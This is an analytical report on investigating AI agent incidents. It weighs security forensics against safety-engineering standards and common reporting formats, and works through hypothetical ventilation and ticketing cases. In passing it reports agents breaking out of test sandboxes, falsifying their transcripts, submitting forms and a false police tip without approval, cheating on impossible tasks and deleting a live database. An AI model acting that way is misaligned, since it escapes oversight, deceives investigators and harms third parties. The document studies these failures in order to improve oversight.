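Security forensics investigators usually try to learn how an intruder got in, what they touched, and whether they are still there. A control incident may have no intruder. NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that a control incident starts with the AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is an attack on a system or its information. They add that a control incident need not involve computer security at all. An agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders without permission or move machinery. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that AI incidents can arise in the application and in the meaning of the text it handles, rather than in the underlying infrastructure.

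Defenders of the security approach can answer that security teams have always dealt with insiders too, such as an employee who copies a customer list before joining a competitor. That employee has not broken in either. Investigators compare what the employee did with what the job required, and ask why the employee's permissions allowed more. The same questions apply well to an agent. They would have helped in the visa case, where the agent used a form open to anyone for a purpose nobody had approved.

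The comparison becomes weaker when investigators ask about motive. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately deal with decisions whose rationale nobody can observe. Microsoft makes a related point, that the root cause of a harmful output "is not a line of code" but a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and user inputs. A security team can repair a flaw in a program and test the repair, but it has no equivalent routine for an agent's tendency to cheat on impossible tasks.

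In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, security methods established which systems the agents entered and how, but the explanations for the agents' behaviour came from studying the models themselves. METR and Redwood Research, which are not forensic firms, did part of that work. A security procedure could include a step for calling in such specialists, but neither SP 800-61 nor ISO/IEC 27043 sets out how they should proceed.

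The claim that an agent is software with credentials also has a weakness, because the credentials may belong to someone else. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) warns that when agents use human credentials, organisations lose non-repudiation, the ability to prove who performed an action. If a purchasing agent works through an employee's account, the supplier's log shows the employee's name. This problem looks fixable with methods from security itself. NIST is exploring how existing identity standards could identify agents separately from people. Amazon Web Services (2026) advises organisations to assign a human owner to every non-human identity and to plan how to revoke each one.

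Other people in the security industry take a middle position. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, rejects both the claim that existing plans are enough and the claim that organisations should start again. In his abstract for NIST's workshop, he argues that the response cycle still applies but that agents open a "crack" in each phase:

- Signs of trouble move into the model's reasoning, where conventional detection does not look.
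- Responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it may do, because isolating part of a network may not be enough.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for those who govern the system, as well as repaired software.
- Forensics fails unless the organisation captured, before the incident, what it would need to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, is close to this position. His abstract describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, and says that traditional methods were not designed for it. Zenity and CrowdStrike both sell help with this problem, so they have a commercial reason to stress it. But Amazon Web Services, whose speaker emphasised continuity, agrees that customers lack a trail of prompts, model versions and agent decisions, and that records they did not collect beforehand do not exist. Better logging would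 fix much of this, but it would not give investigators a method for interpreting the logs.

### Stopping an agent without destroying the evidence

The most serious practical conflict is between containing an agent and preserving the evidence of why it acted. Terminating an agent can delete the text it was working from, its temporary files and its unsent messages to other agents. Reverting to an earlier model or changing the instructions makes it harder to recreate the conditions of the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend two controls that could make this problem worse. They advise organisations to use single-use infrastructure where possible and to enforce their control policy automatically. Together, these measures could stop an agent and discard its whole environment within seconds, unless the system has already copied the records elsewhere.

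If investigators wait to stop the agent, it may do more harm or damage the evidence. Some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified parts of their transcripts, so investigators can't assume that a running agent won't alter its records.

Switching off a hacked computer destroys whatever is in its memory, so security teams often isolate the machine first, then copy its data, starting with the most short-lived. A team could treat an agent the same way by revoking its credentials and blocking its network access, pausing it, and copying its working state and logs before shutting it down. OpenAI's responders followed part of this routine with the files in the outside storage account.

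Partial containment can also help. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST asks organisations in the draft to define when they will disable an AI system's autonomy during a response, and to include containment procedures specific to AI. An agent without autonomy could keep running while a person approves each action, which limits the harm and keeps more of the system intact. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. It proposes judging AI systems in advance by how well people can observe and control them.

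This routine works best for an organisation that runs its own models. A deployer that rents a model can save its own logs and instructions, but it cannot copy the model, and the supplier may update or withdraw it before the investigation ends. A contract could require the supplier to keep the version involved in an incident available for a fixed period afterwards.

The law can also affect the order of steps. Under Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities of a serious incident before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. According to Standard Intelligence, an unofficial compliance guide, this means organisations should preserve evidence before they revert to an earlier model or change any settings, except while the system is causing harm. A standard could turn this into a simple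 rule with parts an auditor could check: cut off the agent's access at once if harm is continuing, copy the evidence before any further change, and record what was lost and who decided to accept the loss.

### People and organisations outside

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the Key Practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the practices mainly address the organisations that run agents, which also hold most of the evidence. The practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to see that evidence.

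The document calls for coordination with affected parties (practice 8) and a channel through which they can report incidents (practice 2). The channel helps only if victims know whose agent caused the incident. Hugging Face did not know at first, and the recipients of the visa forms and the false tip had no obvious reason to suspect an agent. If agents had to identify themselves to the systems they contact, more victims would know whom to ask, though an agent that evades its other restrictions might evade this one too.

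Ordinary incident response already serves some victims well. Hugging Face detected an intrusion, replaced its credentials and announced the breach without needing new guidance. But the police department that received a false murder tip had suffered no intrusion and had little to gain from a security procedure. In cases like that, whoever ran the agent has to search the records and tell the people affected.

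Cybersecurity also has a poor record of telling outsiders what went wrong. In a 2026 talk included in Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream*, the security specialists Adam Shostack and Adrian Sanabria argue that every industry concerned with safety has a process for publishing the details of its failures, and that cybersecurity does not. A standard based on security procedures might lead to the same secrecy, even though practice 10 calls for sharing information publicly. Security teams do have a reason for secrecy that many accident investigators lack, which is that a detailed account of an unfixed weakness helps attackers. Anthropic gave that reason, among others, for limiting what it published in October. Delaying publication until the weakness is fixed would address much of this concern.

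## The case for building on safety engineering standards

Before a machine enters service, safety engineers list the ways it could hurt people, estimate how likely each one is, and add controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. This hazard analysis is a prediction, and an incident is evidence that the prediction was wrong. On this view, after restoring the service and fixing any bug, the team still has to correct the analysis before closing the investigation, because other controls, and perhaps other machines, depend on the same mistaken assumption.

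OpenAI's quick repair of its package service in July 2026 is a good argument for building on safety engineering standards. If a rule had required OpenAI to revise a written hazard analysis before it resumed testing, someone would have had to list "agents search for a way out of the sandbox" as a hazard and then ask which of the other controls would hold against such agents.

An incident can happen even if the hazard analysis was correct, since one accident is compatible with a prediction of one per century. Analysts may have missed the hazard or underestimated it, a control may not have worked as claimed, or the event may have been a rare one that everybody had knowingly accepted. The analysis can remain valid only in the last case, and investigators need figures to show that this case applies.

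### Where a finding goes

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when needed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, repeats the definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as solvent vapour in a laboratory. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

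Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards with their causes, estimated risks and controls. They can use an investigator's findings to add a hazard to the log, add a cause to an existing entry, or change a risk estimate.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes it as "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence". If a finding from an incident investigation contradicts one of the claims or undermines the evidence for it, the system's owner has to find better evidence, narrow the claim, or stop using the system.

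A safety management system is the set of routines a whole organisation uses to manage safety risk. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) lists four usual components: safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the controls work) and promotion (training and communication). Under such a system, the investigator asks which routine should have caught the problem earlier, and the organisation changes that routine.

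The evidence that safety management systems reduce accidents is mixed. Wichner, who works at the driverless car company Waymo, and colleagues report that airlines had 44% fewer accidents in 2015–2023 than in 2005–2014, before most of them had such a system, but much else about flying also changed over those years. In US public transit, reportable safety events rose from 389 to 512 per 100 million vehicle miles in roughly a decade. The US rate of workplace deaths also rose slightly. Both increases came despite efforts to adopt safety management.

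### What the standards require after a failure

IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, and many sector standards are based on it. Johnson and Bowell, in *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents*, point out that its first edition required developers and operators to learn from incidents, and suppliers to correct defects and tell users about them, but gave no details on how to do so. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), where Bowell worked, commissioned a project to fill this gap. HSE's three-part *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems* presents the results, including a recommended scheme.

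Johnson and Bowell proposed tracing each cause of an incident to the stage of the system's life at which somebody could have prevented it. Their checklist covers hazard identification, design, installation, testing, operation and later modification, as well as problems that affect several stages, such as poor documentation or a lack of competent staff. Investigators follow a flowchart for minor incidents and build a fuller model of events and causal factors for serious ones.

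One case is a fatal accident at a gravel plant. A mechanic was working inside a mill after a faulty circuit breaker had cut its power. When an electrician and the foreman reset the breaker, the mill started and killed the mechanic. About three months earlier, someone had reprogrammed the mill's controller, which unintentionally made machines restart after a power failure if their switches were still on. An initial analysis would classify the accident under modification, because the checks after the reprogramming missed the restart. The accident had other causes, including the failure to lock out the power during the repair. An agent's supplier makes a similar change whenever it updates the model, and the deployer may not notice.

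The safety industries are less of a model in practice than this case suggests. Johnson and Bowell's project involved visits to ten organisations in sectors including nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals. One company had 750 incidents a year, investigated six in detail, and carried out only one special investigation of an electronic system. User organisations often found it hard to tell whether electronics had contributed to an incident, and the suppliers had no specific method for analysing causes. These visits took place more than twenty years ago, and practice may have improved since.

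Voting on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, using a classification from TR 5469. AI technology is in class I if engineers can develop and check it under existing safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gap, and in class III if they cannot identify such methods. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I software. It also applies to class II software when used with a new specification, TS 22440, but does not list class III software in its scope.

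TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Under the report's clause on incident feedback, a system's incident statistics provide continuing evidence of its safety, and developers use reported incidents to extend their test scenarios. Operators also consider stepping in when field data show that an assumption behind the system's safety no longer holds. However, the clause has no steps for finding out why an incident happened.

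TS 22440 will succeed TR 5469 and will contain requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover risk factors, processes, methods and system architectures, and engineers will use them together with the functional safety standards for their field. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise specified. Neither description mentions incident investigation.

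IEEE has approached the subject through fail-safe design, which means building a system so that it ends up in a safe state when something goes wrong. IEEE (2024) describes its standard 7009 as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. An investigator could use it as a yardstick by asking whether the system had such a mechanism and whether it worked. (IEEE 7001, on transparency, bears more on what records exist.)

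On 12 November 2024 IEEE approved a further project, P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which is still active. It covers the capabilities people need to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously, as part of a safety management system. Intervention is mainly incident response, but the final text may go further. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace reports that the working group he chairs searched the literature for terms such as "near miss" and "root cause analysis" while preparing its first extension of 7009. Search terms are weak evidence of what a standard will require, and Wallace states that he does not speak for IEEE.

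IEC 62740, published in 2015, comes closest to a procedure for causal analysis. It covers the principles of root cause analysis, the steps the process should include, and the strengths and weaknesses of available techniques. A committee writing a standard for AI agents could refer to it for the general process and add only the requirements specific to agents.

### CAST, step by step

Many accidents involve no broken part. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car travelling at normal speed when something else moves into its path. Agent incidents are often like this, because the software runs as built and still does the wrong thing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for such accidents. She treats an accident as a failure of control, including control by managers and regulators as well as by machines.

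In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs the ventilation at a university, including the fume extraction in 20 chemistry laboratories, and tries to save energy. One evening it switches off the extraction in a laboratory where a researcher is working with a solvent. A vapour alarm sounds and she leaves unharmed, so this is a near miss. A CAST investigation would have five steps.

1. Assemble the basic facts. Investigators define the system, the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it: extraction has to run whenever anyone is in the room. They list the events without judging them. The activity log shows that the agent checked the booking calendar, found no booking, and sent the "off" command. This raises questions, such as why the fan controller obeyed.
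2. Model the control structure. They draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The agent commands the fan controller, facilities staff set the agent's permissions, the safety office approves changes, and a supplier updates the model.
3. Examine each controller. They ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what it took to be true, and why. The agent took an empty calendar to mean an empty room, and had no sensor to correct it. Facilities staff believed that the agent could only reduce the airflow, which had been true until the supplier added a new tool in the spring. The safety office never saw that change, because it reviewed only changes to equipment.
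4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Researchers had twice complained that the extraction had stopped, but the helpdesk filed this under "comfort". Energy targets had also given staff a reason to leave the agent's permissions wide.
5. Make recommendations. Investigators propose changes, give each one an owner, and plan how to check that it works.

An investigation that stopped at "the agent misread the calendar" would have an accurate finding, but it would leave the university with the same gap in its reviews and the same misfiled complaints.

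CAST takes time, so it suits serious events better than minor ones. Two teams using it may draw different control structures for the same building. It also doesn't produce a failure rate, so anyone updating a risk estimate has to calculate the rate separately.

### How the finding changes the numbers

The university's hazard log already included extraction stopping while someone is working, with a wrong command from the agent as one possible cause. Engineers had estimated the rate at 0.002 per laboratory per year, or once in 500 years, because the agent had never made this mistake in simulation, but the calendar had been accurate in every simulated run.

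By the time of the incident, the agent had run 20 laboratories for six months, or 10 laboratory-years. At the earlier estimate of 0.002 wrongful shutdowns per laboratory-year, the expected number was 10 × 0.002 = 0.02, and the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. One event therefore casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. On its own, the event suggests a rate of 0.1 per laboratory-year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0025 to 0.56, which is too wide to be much use.

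The investigators then search the activity log and find three earlier shutdowns of occupied laboratories. Four events in 10 laboratory-years give a rate of 0.4 per laboratory-year, with an interval from about 0.11 to 1.0. Even the low end of that range is more than 50 times the old estimate. Most of this correction comes from searching the log, which nobody would have done without an investigation.

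If one shutdown in 20 injured someone, the estimated injury rate would rise from 0.0001 to 0.02 per laboratory-year, or one injury every two and a half years across the 20 laboratories. If the university tolerates no more than 0.0001 per laboratory-year, it would have to cut the risk by a factor of 200.

The university decides to fit an interlock, a simple sensor and relay that keep the extraction on whenever someone is in the room, whatever the agent commands. To bring the risk back within the limit, the interlock must fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for such functions. For a function needed less than once a year, level 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, so the university specifies a level 2 interlock with a failure probability of at most 0.005.

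| | Before the investigation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shutdowns per laboratory-year | 0.002 | 0.4 without the interlock, 0.002 with it |
| Hazard log | Cause: wrong command from the agent. Control: tests in simulation | New cause: people in the room without a booking. New control: interlock |
| Safety case | Claim: the agent will not stop extraction in an occupied laboratory. Evidence: simulations | Claim: no command can stop it while the interlock works. Evidence: the interlock's design and regular tests |
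| Safety management system | The safety office reviews changes to equipment | It also reviews changes to the agent's model, tools and permissions |

The new safety case no longer depends on the agent's judgement. TR 5469 covers the use of a safety function without AI to protect people from equipment that an AI system controls. The alternative would be to improve the agent and show from experience that it had become safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.002 events per laboratory-year, the university would need about 1,500 laboratory-years without an event, which would take 20 laboratories 75 years. Every update to the model would arguably restart the count.

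### From finding to corrective action

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on AI management systems, covers what an organisation does after something goes wrong. Its clause on nonconformity and corrective action follows a pattern common to ISO's management standards. The organisation controls the problem and deals with the consequences. It then determines the cause, checks for similar problems elsewhere, makes any needed changes, reviews whether they worked, and keeps records. An auditor can check that each step took place.

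The clause is triggered by a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, so it can miss cases where an agent does harm without breaking one. The university, for example, had no rule against the agent relying on the calendar. A hazard analysis can supply the missing requirement, such as "extraction runs whenever anyone is in the room", which the agent did break, even though nobody had foreseen how.

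A standard for agents could require investigators to identify, for each finding, the entry in the hazard analysis that the incident contradicted, or to record that there was none. They would then name the person responsible for the corrective change, the test that will show whether it worked, and the date of that test. An auditor could verify each of these records, and they may be the most useful thing safety engineering has to offer. Johnson and Bowell found that some large companies already tracked their safety recommendations well, but that companies rarely classified the causes of incidents formally. That makes it hard to notice when the same cause recurs.

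Safety engineers also rank corrective actions, preferring to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only then to rely on instructions or warnings. The university could take away the agent's power to switch off extraction, which would be safest but would lose some of the energy savings. An instruction never to switch it off in an occupied laboratory would be the cheapest change, but it would not have helped in this case because the agent took the room to be empty.

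The changes made after the 2026 incidents can be ranked on the same scale. OpenAI removed the package service and Anthropic cut off internet access, and each change eliminated a hazard, at least for a time. Anthropic's training and classifiers rank lower because neither gives the kind of assurance that a relay does.

### Agents without a full specification

The ventilation agent is a convenient example because it has one job and only a few ways to do it dangerously. A general-purpose agent might both write code and book flights, and it has no complete specification to compare its behaviour with and no list of known failure modes to start from. TR 5469 lists the lack of a prior specification as a problem for testing AI, along with limited test coverage and hard-to-predict behaviour. A large language model that chooses its own actions would probably fall into class III, which the 2025 draft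 of IEC 61508 does not list among the software it applies to.

Failure rates are also hard to estimate for agents. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out, but an agent's errors mostly come from its design and training. IEC calls such failures systematic and accepts in its draft that nobody can generally estimate their probability. Under IEC 61508, developers claim to meet a failure target for these faults by following prescribed methods, which IEC bases on industry experience and judgement. Industry has little comparable experience with agents. Developers can measure how often an agent errs in tests, but TR 5469 warns that such statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in use, which was not the case in the ventilation example.

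Defenders of the safety approach reasonably reply that an analyst can specify what an agent must never do without specifying everything it should do. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. A purchasing agent may have thousands of legitimate uses, but its deployer can still cap its payments and restrict where it sends customer data. TR 5469 describes a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, that keeps an AI system within such limits. It also warns that simple limits can be so tight that the system does little more than imitate the supervision function, which removes the point of using AI.

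They can also answer that the deployer analyses a particular use, with particular tools and permissions, rather than the model in general. This works well for a bank that gives a purchasing agent access to two systems, but less well for a coding agent that can run any command on a computer, or for a developer testing what a new model can do.

Incidents are one of the main ways engineers discover unknown failure modes. Johnson and Bowell expected that some incidents would not fit any stage or requirement in IEC 61508, and treated these incidents as information about the standard's limits. CAST does not need a list of failure modes.

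The Hugging Face breach is harder to answer. The sandboxes served as a safety cage, and the agents, unlike a worn relay, searched for weaknesses in it until they found one. The university's calculation assumes that the interlock fails independently of what the agent does, which would be false if the agent could learn to defeat the sensor. IEC's draft requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but refers to security standards for protection against them. A procedure for agents capable of attacking their own limits would therefore need safety engineering to decide which limits matter and security to test whether they hold.

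### Harm that is not physical

IEC 61508 and TR 5469 define harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The false murder tip, the incomplete visa applications and a leak of customer records all fall outside this definition. An investigator who applied it strictly would find no harm, and so no hazard to log.

IEC's draft also lets engineers use the standard where a failure would have serious economic consequences, but only for systems that protect equipment or products. A committee could write a wider definition of harm for agents, and the steps from finding to hazard log to safety case would still work. The visa case would produce a hazard log entry such as "agent submits a form to a real authority during a test", with internet access as a condition and a block on outgoing submissions as a control.

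Estimating the risk would be harder. Engineers have long ranked physical injuries by severity, but there is no similar agreement on whether a false accusation is worse than a leaked address, or on how many of either would be tolerable. For harms like these, an organisation could keep the hazard log and the safety case but leave out the numerical targets. It would then lose the calculation the university used to work out how reliable its interlock had to be.

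## The case for agreeing on a common report format first

Security responders and safety engineers may disagree about why an agent did harm, but they can record the same date, product and loss. Supporters of a common report format want to agree on how to record such facts before agreeing on how to find causes. Suppose theatres in three countries use the same ticketing agent, and each discovers that it has refunded some customers twice. Each theatre sees only its own case and suspects its own settings. Someone who could compare reports from all three would notice the same product and error and ask the supplier about it. That comparison is hard if one theatre opens a security ticket and another only corrects its accounts.

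A format should also be easier to agree on than a method. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of annotators picked the same faulty step less than half the time, but they would probably have easily agreed on which model the agent used.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that aligning countries' reporting schemes after each country has built its own would be costly and inefficient. They wrote the framework for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The number of formats is already growing. For example, MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system that independent researchers can use to report flaws and incidents.

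Careful companies may have the most to gain from comparable reports. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. He pointed to aviation, where customers trust airlines more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile.

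### From the OECD's framework to a draft standard

An expert group of more than 60 people began work on the OECD framework in 2023. The group collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the AI Incident Database. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that supplied other important details, for a total of 29. None of the four sources is a collection of investigation reports, which may explain why the framework describes harm better than it describes how an agent came to cause it.

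In spring 2025 the OECD presented the framework to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and asked for it to be turned into an international standard. The committee agreed, and the project, ISO/IEC 25870, started on 6 July 2025. Michael Garris, who edits the draft, described its progress at NIST's workshop in May 2026. According to his slides, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the working draft then had 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis, and other. The largest category, incident information, describes the harm.

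The target date for publication is 19 October 2027. ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft, but it still has to pass the committee, enquiry and approval stages. The votes in the last two stages alone take several months, so the schedule has limited room for serious disagreement.

The proposal for the project had the title "Common reporting framework for AI incidents". The draft's title promises only "data elements", which is more accurate. Garris lists five matters that the draft does not cover:

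- how to design, develop, deploy or operate a system for reporting and managing incidents
- who should own and operate such a system
- what criteria determine when someone should report an incident
- who is responsible for reporting it
- who should receive the report.

These omissions make agreement easier, since countries can adopt the same elements without first agreeing on who has to report. They also leave most of the work of building a reporting system to others. The draft doesn't settle enforcement, the anonymity of reporters, or what happens after a report arrives. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, covers all three.

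According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the proposed framework also does not aim to prove that an AI system caused an incident, which "would require further investigation by the appropriate authority."

### A sample report

ISO's guiding principles for the new standard include compatibility with the OECD framework, so the OECD's elements give a fair idea of what a report will contain. Suppose one of the three theatres cancels a show and its agent refunds 340 customers twice, at £40 per refund. The box-office manager might fill in some of the elements like this.

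| Element | Required? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Ticketing agent paid refunds twice |
| Description | Yes | After a cancelled show, the agent sent 340 customers two refunds each |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Yes | Box-office manager, a user of the system |
| Supporting material | Yes | Bank statement |
| Severity | Yes | Incident |
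| Harm type | Yes | Economic |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | 6 March |
| Name and version of the system | No | Product name; version unknown |
| Quantification of harm | No | £13,600 in extra refunds |
| Link to the AI model | No | Left blank |
| Maximum autonomy level | No | High: nobody approves each refund |
| Action taken | No | Ceasing: the manager stopped the agent |

This page is useful. A stranger could tell from it what went wrong, how much it cost and which product was involved, and the manager needed no special knowledge to fill in most of the entries.

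An investigator who spent a week on the case might find several causal factors. The payment company's server was slow that day, so its confirmations arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them. The agent treated the refunds as failed and sent them again. The theatre required a manager to approve any payment above £5,000, but the agent paid the refunds one at a time, so the rule never applied.

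The OECD framework has no separate element for the tools an agent used, its permissions or the order of events. The manager could describe these in the free-text fields after learning about them, but free text is harder to compare. The framework also has no element for the date someone discovered the incident, so reports in this format would not help anyone compare how long OpenAI and Anthropic took to notice what their agents had done in 2026. The elements ISO has added may fill some of these gaps.

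Only seven of the 29 elements are mandatory, and the product's name is not one of them. An investigator would find a pattern across the three theatres only if all three managers had chosen to name the product. This is easy to fix, because Perset and colleagues expect other reporting schemes to make more elements mandatory where they need to.

Security specialists have a different complaint. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI website, points out that the framework does not cover how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness or how widely attackers know about it. Defenders need these facts to decide whether to publish a weakness or keep it secret until it is fixed. The post suggests keeping the common elements and adding others for security incidents only. This seems better than a longer form for everyone, since the theatre manager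 would have nothing to enter under most of the security questions. But it has the same problem as NIST's two categories of incident, since nobody may know at first whether an attacker was involved.

### What a catalogue of 487 records can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of what people can learn from comparable records. It describes 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

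The search covered 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and court reports, and produced 602 candidates. A curator reviewed possible matches and merged 115 duplicates, nearly one candidate in five. Without this review, the count would have been too high. Standard reports with shared identifiers would have saved much of the work.

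Every record needed a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. The curator then labelled who or what acted, how the event became public, whether anyone suffered real harm, and other features such as the agent's autonomy, using "unknown" where the source lacked the information. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the curator's labels, so Kumar and colleagues do not report how often two people labelling independently would agree.

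The harm label separates realised harm from demonstrations, which a news search would mix together. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts only as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to a customer.

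The registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of them (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues reject reading this share as a failure rate. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of agent runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, and the registry doesn't have that number. The 24% is a share of published events, so it depends on who publishes. If security researchers published another 300 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to about 13% without any agent becoming safer. To test this sensitivity, Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, and the share rose to 40%.

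The figures on autonomy are even easier to misread. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which do little on their own, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may explain some of this gap, but the two groups also contain different kinds of records. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records describe attacks seen in the real world or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents. Most of the rest are researchers' findings and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm however autonomous the system is.

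A common format improves the count of incidents, but McGregor's comparison with aviation also requires a measure of use equivalent to miles flown. The closest element in the OECD framework is breadth of deployment, but its options, which range from a pilot project to widespread use, are too coarse for calculating a rate. Regulators would have to get usage figures from developers and deployers in addition to incident reports.

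One finding from the registry still supports a common format. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involves an attacker's instructions. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for failures like Replit's. Finding this gap did not require knowing the root causes of the 92 failures.

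The agent's access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't report whether the safeguards worked. An investigator would want both facts early. A report form could include fields for them, which is a good reason to have one, but the OECD framework has no specific element for either.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, has proposed a fuller record. It published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence to a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to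 Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member would therefore have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, though that belief may help to explain what happened.

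Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's run, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. This list covers much of what the theatre's report left out. An investigator could see from the tool calls that the agent had sent each refund twice, and when.

The draft sets a timetable:

| When | What members do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
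| Within four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

The Linux Foundation's plan for SAFE goes beyond a report format to include structured reviews of the model, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. These reviews would aim to learn from incidents rather than assign blame. SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend shared controls. It could also publish reusable tests and detection rules.

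SAFE's scope, however, is narrower than the OECD's. It mainly covers security, and the double refunds would probably not qualify because the agent had permission to pay refunds and leaked nothing. Anthropic's visa applications might not qualify either, since they went through a form open to anyone.

The draft also depends on goodwill. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, so the companies behind the best-documented incidents of 2026 would have had no duty under it. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so companies have no legal protection for what they disclose. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share, but he was speaking in the first week of the consultation, before anyone had to submit an embarrassing report.

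The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives people who report more protection. In CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, a pilot recalls reporting a minor misunderstanding in the air to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no commercial stake. NASA protected the pilot's identity, and prompt reporting brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. A company reporting to SAFE would have less reason to be frank, especially about its own mistakes. *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the alliance's website, still presents SAFE as a request for comments, so its drafters could add stronger protections, although only governments can grant immunity from penalties.

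### Guesses about the cause

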